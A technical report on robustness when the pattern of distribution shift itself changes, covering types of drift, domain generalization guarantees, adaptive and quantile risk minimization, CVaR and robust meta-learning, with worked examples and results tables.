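# Robustness when the pattern of distribution shift itself changes

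## Distribution shift and changes in its pattern

A machine-learning model learns from examples, and it works well only if new cases resemble them. The training distribution is the probability distribution that produces the examples, and the test distribution is the one that produces the cases the model is used on. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and it usually reduces accuracy. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a camera that ran all summer has to work in snow.

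Engineers prepare for such shifts by gathering data from many hospitals or many kinds of weather, or by letting a deployed model keep updating itself. These preparations rest on a guess about what kinds of change will come, how fast, and in what order. That guess can be wrong. A model prepared for fog and rain may encounter dust, or fog and rain may come and go faster than it can update.

### How two distributions can differ

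Suppose a classifier has to assign a label $y$ to an input $x$, for example the word "cyclist" to an image. The training examples follow a joint distribution $P_{train}(x, y)$ and the later cases follow $P_{test}(x, y)$. Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

$$P(x, y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid y)\,P(y),$$

and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

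In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so $P_{train}(x) \neq P_{test}(x)$, but the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but the correct label for a cyclist is the same.

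In label shift, some labels become more or less common, so $P_{train}(y) \neq P_{test}(y)$, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a diagnostic model encounters label shift during flu season, when more patients have flu but the symptoms of flu don't change.

In concept shift, the right answer for a given input changes, so $P_{train}(y \mid x) \neq P_{test}(y \mid x)$. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a change in tax law, after which the attributes that marked a taxpayer as compliant last year may not do so this year. Some definitions also require $P(x)$ to stay fixed, a stricter case that Webb and colleagues call "pure" class drift.

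Researchers need these types of shift as assumptions as well as descriptions. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that nobody can meaningfully predict the test labels without some assumption about the nature of the shift. It attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and ease of computation, and notes the criticism that these two alone are too narrow for common tasks.

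A calculation from Webb and colleagues shows how hard it is to change one factor alone. A factory makes products a and b in equal numbers, and one in ten of each has a defect. The defect rate of product a is then halved to 0.05. This is a concept shift, because the chance of a defect given the product has changed and the mix of products has not. But the overall defect rate also falls, from 0.1 to 0.075, and product a's share of the defective items drops from a half to a third, so $P(y)$ and $P(x \mid y)$ have changed too. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) derives from Bayes' rule that a change in any one of the four factors forces a change in at least one other.

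### Shifts that unfold over time

The shifts described so far involve only two distributions, one before the shift and one after. Many systems instead face a stream of data, and a shift within a stream is called drift. If $P_t$ is the distribution at time $t$, drift has occurred between times $t$ and $u$ when $P_t \neq P_u$. Researchers who work on streams often call $P_t$ a "concept" and any change in it "concept drift", whichever factor changes, so their term is much broader than concept shift.

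Drift takes a few common forms:

- Abrupt drift switches from one distribution to another at a single moment, the change point. A stock-market crash is close to this.
- Gradual drift mixes the old distribution with the new one until the new one has taken over: $P_t = (1 - f_t)\,P_{old} + f_t\,P_{new}$, where $f_t$ rises from 0 to 1. This happens when technicians test a replacement sensor alongside a faulty one and the readings come now from one, now from the other.
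- Incremental drift passes through a series of intermediate distributions, as when a lens slowly clouds over.
- Recurring drift brings back a distribution that the stream has already produced. People use a phone app one way at home and another way at work, and go back and forth. If the distributions return in a fixed sequence, like the seasons, the drift is cyclical.

Sources draw the line between gradual and incremental drift differently. The list follows *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), where the old and new concepts in a gradual drift remain distinct and stationary throughout the transition. Webb and colleagues call that mixture "probabilistic drift" and use "gradual" for any drift that moves in small enough steps. The forms can also combine. *A Survey on Concept Drift in Process Mining* (2021) points out that in a recurring drift, the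 old process may come back suddenly or gradually.

Three measurements from Webb and colleagues can be used to compare one drift with another. All of them need a distance $D$ between distributions, chosen to suit the application. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between its start and its end. Its path length is the total distance the distribution covers, which exceeds the magnitude if the distribution wanders or doubles back. The drift rate is how far the distribution moves in one time step. An earlier version of the drift rate, which Webb and colleagues credit to Bartlett and co-authors (2000), is $P(f_t \neq f_{t+1})$, the probability that the correct labelling rules at two successive steps disagree.

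### The pattern of shift and how it can change

*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as an unforeseeable change in the process that generates the data, which would hardly include seasonal changes. Webb and colleagues include them and treat predictability as a matter of degree. Drift that follows the time of day, for example, is fairly predictable, but the onset of a market crash is not. The broader definition suits this report better because the predictable part of drift is what a model or its designers can come to rely on.

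Call each setting with its own data distribution an environment: one hospital, one camera, one week. The pattern of shift is then the set of regularities in how environments differ or follow one another. A second-order shift is a change in that pattern. In symbols, a stream of environments has distributions $P_1, P_2, P_3, \ldots$, and some process $Q$ generates this sequence. Ordinary distribution shift means that two members of the sequence differ. Second-order shift means that $Q_{train} \neq Q_{test}$. (Where the sequence carries no information, $Q$ reduces to a meta-distribution, a probability distribution that supplies environments one independent draw at a time.)

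Distribution shift and changes in its pattern can occur independently. For example, a model that has seen a hundred swaps between fog and rain encounters a large distribution shift at the next swap, even though the pattern hasn't changed. The pattern can also change while every input still looks familiar.

A pattern can change in its kind, its frequency or its order. The kind is what differs between environments, such as the weather, the hospital equipment or one of the factors above. The frequency is the number of change points in a given stretch of time for abrupt drift, and the drift rate for continuous drift. The order is the sequence of environments, including whether old ones return and whether there is a trend. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano, 2022) sorts drift itself in a similar way, by its effect on the boundary between classes, its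 speed and its recurrence.

Consider a roadside camera with a classifier that labels passing vehicles. Its training data come from a valley where fog (F) and rain (R) alternate in spells of four days, with fog of every density in no particular sequence. One letter stands for one day, and a number after F gives the density of the fog:

- Training: F F F F R R R R F F F F R R R R
- New kind, with dust (D) in place of rain: F F F F D D D D F F F F D D D D
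- New frequency: F R F R F R F R F R F R F R F R
- New order: F1 F1 F2 F2 F3 F3 F4 F4 F5 F5 F6 F6 F7 F7 F8 F8

Dust introduces unfamiliar images, while the tempo and alternation of the shifts stay the same. What the classifier learned about grey haze or streaks of water may not apply to a brown veil that hides the lower half of a lorry. A new kind of shift can also come from something other than weather. If the road authority decides that electric scooters now count as vehicles, this is a concept shift after a training history of only covariate shifts.

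When fog and rain alternate daily, the classifier sees no new kinds of images. A classifier that never updates and handles fog and rain equally well performs as well as before. One that retunes itself on the last several days of images is worse off, because recent days were a good guide to the next day during training but are now always half fog and half rain. The harm from this second-order shift therefore depends on whether the system relied on the old rate of change.

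In the steady worsening, each day's fog has a density found in the training data and the daily step is small, but the rain no longer returns. An operator who has learned to wait for a bad spell to pass will therefore wait a long time. If the distance between fog and rain is $d$, then after $n$ swaps the path length is $nd$, but the distribution is never further than $d$from where it began. In a drift that keeps going in one direction, the distance from the start grows along with the path. If the fog thickens for long enough, it will become denser than anything in the training data, and the change of order will have become a change of kind.

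Whether the kind of shift has changed also depends on how finely we describe the environments. If we group fog, rain and dust together as "poor visibility", a change from fog to dust is not a change in kind. The useful description matches what the model is sensitive to, which can differ between two models used on the same road.

### A change of frequency in cyberattacks

The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 was close to a pure change in frequency. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), published by CyberScoop, reports that the attackers were using software designed for red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. They combined this software with cheap open models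 or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The resulting agents look for weaknesses in everything a target exposes to the internet and try them in quick succession. Officials said the change was in speed, persistence and low cost, and that neither the vulnerabilities nor the attacks were novel. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they also said the agents' tools offered nothing beyond what a typical attacker could already get.

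For a system that monitors network traffic, quiet periods and attacks are two alternating environments. According to the NCSC, attacks look much as they did before, but traffic switches between the two environments more often. The example is imperfect because the NCSC was describing incidents and had no measurements of data distributions, and because a larger share of hostile traffic is also an ordinary label shift.

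Other analysts in Johnson's article say that attackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to track them by malware "family". The same wave of attacks is therefore a change of frequency for a defender who watches for known weaknesses and a change of kind for one who recognises attackers by their tools.

### The names in use

Several research communities study this problem, and their terminology is inconsistent. Even for ordinary shift, Bayram and colleagues found "concept shift" used for both a change in $P(y \mid x)$ and abrupt drift. "Prior probability shift" usually means a change in $P(y)$, but Webb and colleagues give it as a name for a change in $P(y \mid x)$. An environment, as the term is used here, may be called a "domain", a "task" or a "concept" elsewhere.

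One group of names for changes in the pattern comes from meta-learning, which trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. *Improving the Generalization of Meta-learning on Unseen Domains via Adversarial Shift* (2021) describes the usual set-up, in which the training tasks and the later tasks come from the same task distribution $P(\mathcal{T})$. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "task distribution shift" for cases where the later tasks come from a different distribution. *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for agents that learn from rewards, where the new tasks differ in their rewards or in how the environment responds to actions.

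Research on data streams uses the term volatility, which *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2017 Workshop* (2017) defines as how frequently drift occurs. Theorists of drift work with the drift rate, so for them a change in the pattern of shift is a change in that rate.

| Name | Where it is used | What changes | Way in which the pattern changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task distribution shift | Meta-learning (Wang and colleagues) | The distribution that supplies the tasks | Kind, or the mix of kinds; also called meta-distribution shift |
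| Test-time shift in the space of tasks | Meta-reinforcement learning (Ajay and colleagues) | The rewards or dynamics of the tasks | Kind, or the mix of kinds |
| Volatility shift | Data-stream mining | How often change points occur | Frequency |
| Varying drift rate | Drift theory | How far the distribution moves in one time step | Frequency |
| No common name | Data-stream mining has names for particular orders, such as "recurring" and "cyclical" (Webb and colleagues) | Which environment follows which | Order |

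The two meta-learning names are less general than they sound. If each task is an independent draw from $P(\mathcal{T})$, the tasks have no timing or order, so these names cannot describe a change in how often shifts occur or in what order.

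## Learning from a distribution over environments

Developers often train a model in some environments and deploy it in others. For example, they may train a system on data from twenty hospitals and then use it in other hospitals. Researchers call this problem domain generalization. Much of the theory assumes that the training environments and the new environments come from the same meta-distribution $Q$. If that assumption holds, training can prepare a model for new environments, and researchers can calculate how many training environments it needs.

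### The meta-distribution and its guarantees

The data come about in two steps. Each environment $e$ is an independent draw from $Q$ and has its own distribution $P_e(x, y)$, and the examples collected there are independent draws from $P_e$. A learner receives $n$ environments with $m$ examples each. It then chooses a predictor $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The error of $f$ in environment $e$ is the share of cases it gets wrong there:

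$$\mathrm{err}_e(f) = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim P_e}[f(x) \neq y].$$

*Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (Garg, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with road signs. A classifier trains on images from Florida, Wyoming and Alabama and must work in other states. Within one state, a photograph's coordinates can predict the sign very well, because signs rarely move, but they don't help in a new state. A learner can discover this by comparing the three training states.

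Let $\hat f$ be the predictor that the learner chooses. With enough environments, the following holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_e(\hat f)] \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_e(f)] + \epsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ allows for an unrepresentative training sample, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed gap from the best predictor in the class. The error on both sides is an average over new environments, so the error in some environments can still be high.

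The proof uses only one example from each training environment. These $n$ examples and the later test cases are all independent draws from the overall mixture of environments, so ordinary learning theory applies.

A low average error can hide a high error in one environment, though. Suppose $Q$ gives equal weight to ten environments. Predictor A errs on 10% of cases in nine of them and on 40% in the tenth, while predictor B errs on 15% everywhere. A has the lower mean error, 13% against 15%. The standard method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and picks the predictor with the lowest average error, so it would pick A, even though B would be better for someone who works in the tenth environment.

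Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study a guarantee that takes this into account. They fix an error threshold $\tau$ and ask for a predictor that stays under it in all but a small fraction $\gamma$ of fresh environments:

$$\Pr_{e \sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_e(\hat f) \le \tau] \ge 1 - \gamma.$$

With a threshold of 20%, B passes in every environment and A fails in a tenth of them.

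### How many environments are enough

To prefer B, a learner needs information about the tenth environment. The chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is $0.9^n$, which is 35% for ten draws and doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th. In each of the other nine environments, A errs on 10% of cases and B on 15%, so a learner that has missed the tenth will favor A, and a million more examples from those nine would only strengthen that preference.

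Dwork and colleagues give the general version of this argument. They call the number of environments a learner needs the domain sample complexity. Their algorithm estimates the error of every candidate predictor in every training environment and picks the predictor whose largest error is smallest, which is a form of worst-case training over environments. They assume that some predictor in the class stays below $\tau$ by a margin of slightly more than $\alpha$ in every environment that $Q$ can produce. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the fraction of fresh environments in which the chosen predictor exceeds $\tau$ is at most of the order of

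$$\frac{D \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

$D$, the domain shattering dimension, is the size of the largest set of environments that the predictors can split in every possible way. However we divide such a set into two groups, some predictor has error below $\tau - \alpha$ in every environment in one group and above $\tau$ in every environment in the other. Within the set, the learner can't infer anything about a predictor's success in some environments from its success in others. If all environments are much alike, $D$ is at most 1. For a fixed margin $\alpha$, $D$ is at most a constant times the VC dimension, the standard measure of how rich a class of predictors is.

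The number of examples per environment, $m$, doesn't appear in this formula. The learner needs enough examples to estimate each error accurately, but examples beyond that make no difference.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that no algorithm could do much better, even one that receives the complete distribution $P_e$ of every training environment. They construct a $Q$ that mostly produces an easy environment in which every candidate predictor is perfect. With probability $4\gamma$ it instead produces one of $D$ difficult environments. Each difficult environment has two possible versions, and no predictor stays under the threshold in both. A coin toss decides in advance which version is used, so the learner can only guess the version of a difficult environment it hasn't seen. To meet the guarantee, it must have seen about half of the difficult environments, which takes at least $D/(16\gamma)$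 draws from $Q$. With $D = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, that is 25 draws.

This lower bound doesn't hold for every family of environments. The construction adds a few environments to the original family and uses a slightly stricter threshold. A learner needs no training environments for some families, such as those in which no two environments share inputs and the right answer for each input is known in advance.

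A result on decision trees from Garg and colleagues separates the two kinds of data. A tree with $s$ leaves labels the examples, which have $k$ yes-or-no features, and each environment contains only examples from a single leaf. The expected error of their algorithm is then less than

$$\frac{s}{n} + \frac{2k}{m}.$$

The term $s/n$ comes from leaves that no training environment covered, and $2k/m$ from leaves that the learner saw but didn't learn exactly. For 10 leaves, 100 features, 100 environments and 10,000 examples in each, the bound is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. Ten times as many examples per environment would lower it to 0.102, while ten times as many environments would lower it to 0.03.

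A few environments can be enough under certain assumptions about how they differ. Another theorem from Garg and colleagues considers a learner that keeps only features correlated with the label in every training environment. It assumes that reliable features behave identically everywhere and that each unreliable feature is only weakly correlated with the label in more than a tenth of environments. The probability that the learner still keeps a given unreliable feature after $n$ environments is then below $0.9^n$, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

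They tested a variant of this learner on telling students' web pages from teachers', training it on 711 pages from four universities and testing it on pages from a hundred others. One of the strongest predictors was the token "19", because the student pages from some universities had been downloaded at 19:00 and the page headers recorded the time. The learner penalised words whose correlation with the page type varied between universities, which exposed "19" as unreliable. It generally made fewer errors than a learner that used overall correlation alone.

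One example per environment is enough for the average error, as the short proof above shows. A guarantee about the fraction of environments needs more, because the learner must estimate the error in each one. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025), which studies models that output a set of possible labels, likewise gives separate minimums for the number of environments and the number of examples in each.

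In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a requirement of the form $m \ge a/n + b$, where $m$ is the number of examples per environment and $n$ is the number of environments. The examples needed per environment fall as environments are added, but never below $b$. The proof assumes that one shared classifier fits the training environments at least as well as a separate classifier fitted to each. This assumption is false if two environments attach different labels to the same input, so the formula is reliable only where a single classifier suits all the environments.

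### Adaptive risk minimization

A predictor can also adjust to each environment. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, give the example of a handwritten character that could be a 2 with a loop or an "a". If the same person's other 2s have no loop, the character is probably an "a", and a model can learn this from an unlabeled page of their handwriting.

Adaptive risk minimization (ARM) trains a model to make such adjustments by rehearsing them on the training environments. The model has parameters $\theta$, and an adaptation procedure $h$ with parameters $\phi$ changes them. Each training step goes as follows:

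1. Pick a training environment at random, with equal chances for all, and draw a batch of $K$ labelled examples from it.
2. Set the labels aside and adapt the model to the inputs: $\theta' = h(\theta, x_1, \ldots, x_K; \phi)$.
3. Predict the labels of the same batch with $\theta'$ and measure the loss against the true labels.
4. Change $\theta$ and $\phi$ so as to reduce this loss.

After deployment, the model adapts to each unlabelled batch as in step 2 and then makes its predictions. Training measures the loss only after adaptation, so $\theta$ has to be a good starting point for adaptation but doesn't have to predict well without it.

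Zhang and colleagues tested three versions of $h$. In ARM-CML, a second network condenses each input in the batch into a vector, and the main network receives the average of these vectors along with each input. ARM-BN uses batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance. These statistics are normally fixed after training, but ARM-BN recomputes them from the current batch. ARM-LL learns a loss function that needs no labels and takes a gradient step on it.

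The method can work only if the inputs reveal the labelling rule, meaning that $P_e(x)$ determines $P_e(y \mid x)$ for the environments that $Q$ produces. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by Blanchard and co-authors showing that, under this condition, an ideal adaptive model is as accurate in almost every environment as the best predictor made for that environment alone. The condition fails if two environments look the same but need different labels. For example, if the road authority decides that scooters count as vehicles, the correct labels change without any change in the camera's images.

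The main experiments used four image datasets. This table gives the accuracy in the worst test environment, in per cent:

| Dataset | ERM | Batch normalization recomputed, without ARM training | ARM-BN | ARM-CML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 0 to 130 degrees | 74.5 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| Handwriting of new users | 62.4 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 70.9 |
| Small photographs with new corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) | 54.1 | 60.6 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
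| Photographs of more classes with new corruptions (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 20.3 | 26.5 | 28.3 | 29.1 |

Part of the gain on the rotated digits comes from sampling every rotation equally often. Large rotations were rare in the training data, and this change alone raised the worst-case accuracy from 74.5% to 80.3%, without any adaptation. ARM-CML reached 88.0%. The same architecture trained on batches that mixed all the rotations got only 63.5%, so it matters that each training batch comes from a single environment.

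On the corrupted photographs, ARM training added much less. The 22 test corruptions were mostly of different types from the 56 in training, so these tests already involve a moderate meta-distribution shift. On CIFAR-10-C, ARM-BN beat plain recomputation by 1.1 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (2020), reported a larger gap, 71.1% against 62.5%, which shrank after the team reworked the code and tuned all the methods further. ARM training seems to help most when the later environments resemble the training ones, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

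Results on WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, were mixed. ARM-BN raised accuracy on tumour identification from 70.3% to 87.2%, but recomputing the statistics without ARM training gave 88.6%. On one set of satellite images, average accuracy fell from 53.0% with ERM to 42.0%.

Later comparisons were also unfavourable to ARM. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) lists average accuracies of 61.7% for ARM and 63.3% for ERM on DomainBed, a standard set of image benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues had argued that adaptation can help little on such benchmarks, because one relation between input and label fits all the environments. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) wrote that no proposal for domain generalization convincingly outperformed ERM. Their own method still adapts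 to unlabelled inputs, treating earlier ones as context, much as a language model treats its prompt, and they report significant gains from it.

### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood and colleagues keep a single fixed predictor but change what it minimises. Every predictor $f$ has a certain average loss, or risk, in each environment. Since the environments are random draws from $Q$, the risk is a random quantity too. Its $\alpha$-quantile is the smallest value $t$ such that

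$$\Pr_{e \sim Q}[\mathrm{risk}_e(f) \le t] \ge \alpha.$$

Quantile risk minimization picks the predictor for which this value is lowest. At $\alpha = 1$ it minimises the risk in the worst environment that $Q$ can produce, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it minimises the median risk. For A and B, with the error rate as the risk, the choice depends on whether $\alpha$ is above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, A's quantile is 10% and B's is 15%, so the method picks A. At 0.95, A's quantile jumps to 40% and the method picks B.

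In practice the learner has only a handful of risks, one for each training environment. The algorithm, EQRM, fits a smooth curve to them, finds its $\alpha$-quantile and adjusts the predictor to lower that quantile. The raw values alone would imply that no future environment can be worse than the worst one in training, but the smooth curve has a tail that extends beyond that worst risk.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one with more data. Adding examples per environment makes the risk value $t$ more accurate, and adding environments makes the fraction $\alpha$ more accurate. With few environments, a higher $\alpha$ still gives a more cautious predictor, but $\alpha$ can't be trusted as a probability.

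The largest photographic test was iWildCam, where a model identifies animals in camera-trap pictures. Each camera is an environment, with 243 for training and 48 for testing. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the 0.9-quantile of the loss was 1.81, against 2.73 for ERM. The mean loss also fell, from 1.31 to 0.98, although the method isn't designed to reduce it. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the test cameras may not be a representative sample from $Q$, since WILDS tends to use harder environments for testing. On a dataset of molecules with over 40,000 environments, the mean loss rose slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053 at $\alpha = 0.99$, but the loss in the worst environment dropped from 16.04 to 7.16.

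They also used ColoredMNIST, where a model has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Red digits belong to the lower group 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Digit shape predicts the right group 75% of the time in all three. ERM relied on colour and scored 27.9%. EQRM scored 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits, but reached only 53.4% without an initial period of ordinary training.

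The quantile guarantee can't explain this success, because the test environment is not plausibly another draw from the process that produced the 80% and 90% training environments. It helped that those environments already differed in how well colour predicted the label. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, EQRM favours predictors with the same risk in every environment, and here that meant ignoring colour.

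On DomainBed, EQRM averaged 64.1%, slightly above ERM's 63.3% but below the 64.6% of CORAL, an older method that aligns the statistics of the training environments. DomainBed's datasets have only four or six environments each, too few to compare quantiles.

### When the meta-distribution changes

Suppose the tenth environment now makes up half of all draws, and the other nine make up the rest. The environments themselves and both predictors are unchanged.

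| | A, tenth environment is 10% of draws | A, tenth environment is 50% of draws | B, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 13% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.9-quantile of error | 10% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.95-quantile of error | 40% | 40% | 15% |
| Environments with error above 20% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

A's mean is $10 + 30w$ per cent, where $w$ is the weight of the tenth environment, so B becomes the better choice once $w$ exceeds one sixth. Past that point, a learner that minimised the mean or the 0.9-quantile under the old $Q$ has the wrong predictor, A, while one that minimised the 0.95-quantile already has B.

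The theorems remain true for $Q_{train}$, but each relies on a step that isn't valid for a different $Q_{test}$. In the theorem on average error, that step treats one example from each training environment as a sample of the data the model will be given later.

The proof by Dwork and colleagues draws $2n$ environments from $Q$ and splits them at random into $n$ that the learner sees and $n$ that it doesn't. If a predictor fails in many of the $2n$, all the failures are very unlikely to land in the unseen half. This argument requires each environment to be equally likely to land in either half, which is no longer true when the two halves come from different meta-distributions.

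In quantile risk minimization, the curve fitted to the training risks describes how a predictor's risk varies under $Q_{train}$. Under a different $Q_{test}$, the same predictor has a different curve, and $\alpha$ is no longer the probability that its risk stays below $t$. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that training and test environments are rarely independent draws from the same distribution, since hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data to fit the assumption of independent draws. A model trained on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and deployed in all US hospitals should succeed with probability about $\alpha$.

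The loss depends on whether $Q_{test}$ reweights familiar environments or adds new ones. If no environment becomes more than $c$ times as likely, a predictor that failed in a fraction $\gamma$ of environments now fails in at most $c\gamma$. In the example, $c$ is 5, and A's failure rate rises from 10% to exactly 50%. A learner that expects a change of this size can aim for a failure rate five times lower, which takes roughly five times as many training environments.

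Reweighting is less of a problem for a model that adapts to each environment. If a model can recognize the tenth environment from its inputs, it could behave like A in the other nine and like B in the tenth. Its mean error would be 10.5% before the change and 12.5% after it. In the ideal case that Blanchard and co-authors describe, the model is already the best possible in each environment, so the weights don't matter. But real models have limited data and capacity, and may have learned little about environments that were rare in training.

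For an environment that $Q_{train}$ could never produce, no finite $c$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. B's error is a steady 15% across ten environments, but it could be 60% in an eleventh. An adaptive model may do worse than a fixed one in such an environment if the new inputs resemble those of a familiar environment but have different labels. In the hospital plan, a shift of patients towards rural hospitals would be a reweighting, while a hospital that opens later with equipment nobody had before would be a new environment.

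Some bounds don't assume a shared $Q$ and instead add a term for the distance between training and test environments. In Zheng's bound, this term is proportional to the average distance over all pairs of one training and one test environment, and it doesn't shrink as the learner collects more environments or examples. The term is also large when $Q$ hasn't changed but produces very different environments, so its size doesn't indicate whether a second-order shift has occurred.

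## Preparing for a range of environment distributions

A learner that minimises mean error over its training environments picks predictor A, which becomes the wrong choice once the tenth environment makes up half of all draws. The learner could have avoided this by preparing for a range of meta-distributions instead of one. Robust methods do this by looking for the predictor with the lowest worst-case error across that range.

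### Uncertainty sets over environments

An uncertainty set is the collection of distributions against which a robust method guards. Here its members are meta-distributions, and a common choice is every $Q$ within some distance of the training one:

$$\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon = \{Q : D(Q_{train}, Q) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

$D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the set. The learner then solves

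$$\min_{f}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim Q}[\mathrm{err}_e(f)].$$

For each predictor, the inner maximum finds the meta-distribution in the set under which the predictor's mean error is highest. The outer minimum picks the predictor with the lowest such error. If $\varepsilon = 0$, the set contains only $Q_{train}$ and the objective is the ordinary mean error. If the set contains every possible mix of the training environments, the objective is the error on the worst training environment.

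If $Q_{test}$ lies in the set, the mean error after deployment can't exceed the inner maximum, apart from estimation error. The guarantee therefore depends on the choice of set. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this choice a long-standing problem with little theory to guide it. It recommends training with several sets and comparing the results in test environments, which requires the developer to have such environments.

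### Conditional value at risk

One uncertainty set has a particularly simple meaning. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean error over the worst fraction $b$ of environments. It equals the highest mean error under any reweighting that obeys

$$q_e \le \frac{p_e}{b},$$

where $p_e$ is an environment's old share of the draws and $q_e$ its new one. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) gives the set in this form.

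The two are equal because the most harmful reweighting raises the worst environment's share to its limit, then the second worst's, and so on until the new shares add up to one. Each environment with a nonzero new share now has $1/b$ times its old share, so together these environments made up a fraction $b$ of the old distribution. The mean over this worst fraction $b$ is the CVaR.

For the two predictors from the previous section, the scores are:

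| $b$ | Largest share the tenth environment can reach | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 16.7% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 40% | 15% |

At $b = 0.5$, one of A's worst five environments has an error of 40% and the other four have 10%, for an average of 16%. The learner therefore prefers B, but 16% understates the error A would have if the tenth environment made up half of all draws. Guarding against that change requires $b = 0.2$, where A's average error is 25%.

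A quantile can miss how bad the worst environments are. A's 0.9-quantile stays at 10% however high the error in the tenth environment gets, whereas its CVaR rises with that error. But a small $b$ leaves little data to learn from. With twenty training hospitals and $b = 0.1$, the score depends only on the two worst hospitals.

The learner doesn't have to search through all the reweightings, because CVaR also equals

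$$\min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mathrm{err}_e(f) - t,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

The best $t$ is the error that separates the worst fraction $b$ from the rest. For A at $b = 0.2$, this error is 10%, and the formula gives $10 + \frac{1}{0.2}(0.1 \times 30) = 25$%.

A milder option is to average CVaR with the plain mean. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that this also sets a minimum for every environment's share. With equal weights on CVaR and the mean, and $b = 0.2$, no environment can lose more than half of its old share, and A scores 19%.

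### Training on the worst tasks

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, applied CVaR to meta-learning, where each environment is a small learning task. They built on MAML, a method that looks for starting parameters from which a model can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. Their version, DR-MAML, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and adapt the model to each one, using a few examples.
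2. Measure the loss on further examples from the same task.
3. Use these losses to estimate the threshold above which the worst fraction $b$ of tasks lies.
4. Update the starting parameters using only the tasks above the threshold.

In one experiment, the model had to reconstruct a sine curve from five points. Most training tasks were easy and a few were hard, while the 490 test tasks covered the whole range, so the test included a meta-distribution shift. With $b = 0.3$, DR-MAML had a mean squared error of 0.89, against 1.09 for a method that trains on the single worst task in each batch. DR-MAML did worse on the worst test task, with an error of 2.91 against 2.28. It also had a lower average error than ordinary MAML, which Wang, Lv and colleagues attribute partly to the mismatch between training and test tasks.

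In another experiment, the model had to sort photographs from mini-ImageNet into five classes after seeing one example of each. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Average, eight training tasks | Worst training task | Average, four new tasks | Worst new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally (MAML) | 70.1 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 44.7 |
| Single worst task | 63.2 | 60.7 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
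| Worst half (DR-MAML) | 70.2 | 63.4 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

DR-MAML raised accuracy by 15 points on the worst training task but by only 2.4 points on the worst new task. It also doesn't always score highest on its own measure. In a test with twenty classes of handwritten characters, its accuracy on the worst half of new tasks was 66.4%, while a method that trains on the single worst task reached 68.5%.

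### Predicting which tasks are hard

Finding the worst tasks takes extra computation, because the learner has to evaluate $B/b$ tasks to keep $B$ for an update. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces this evaluation with a prediction. A small model learns from past losses which tasks are likely to be hard, and the learner trains on the tasks that score highest on predicted loss plus a bonus for uncertainty.

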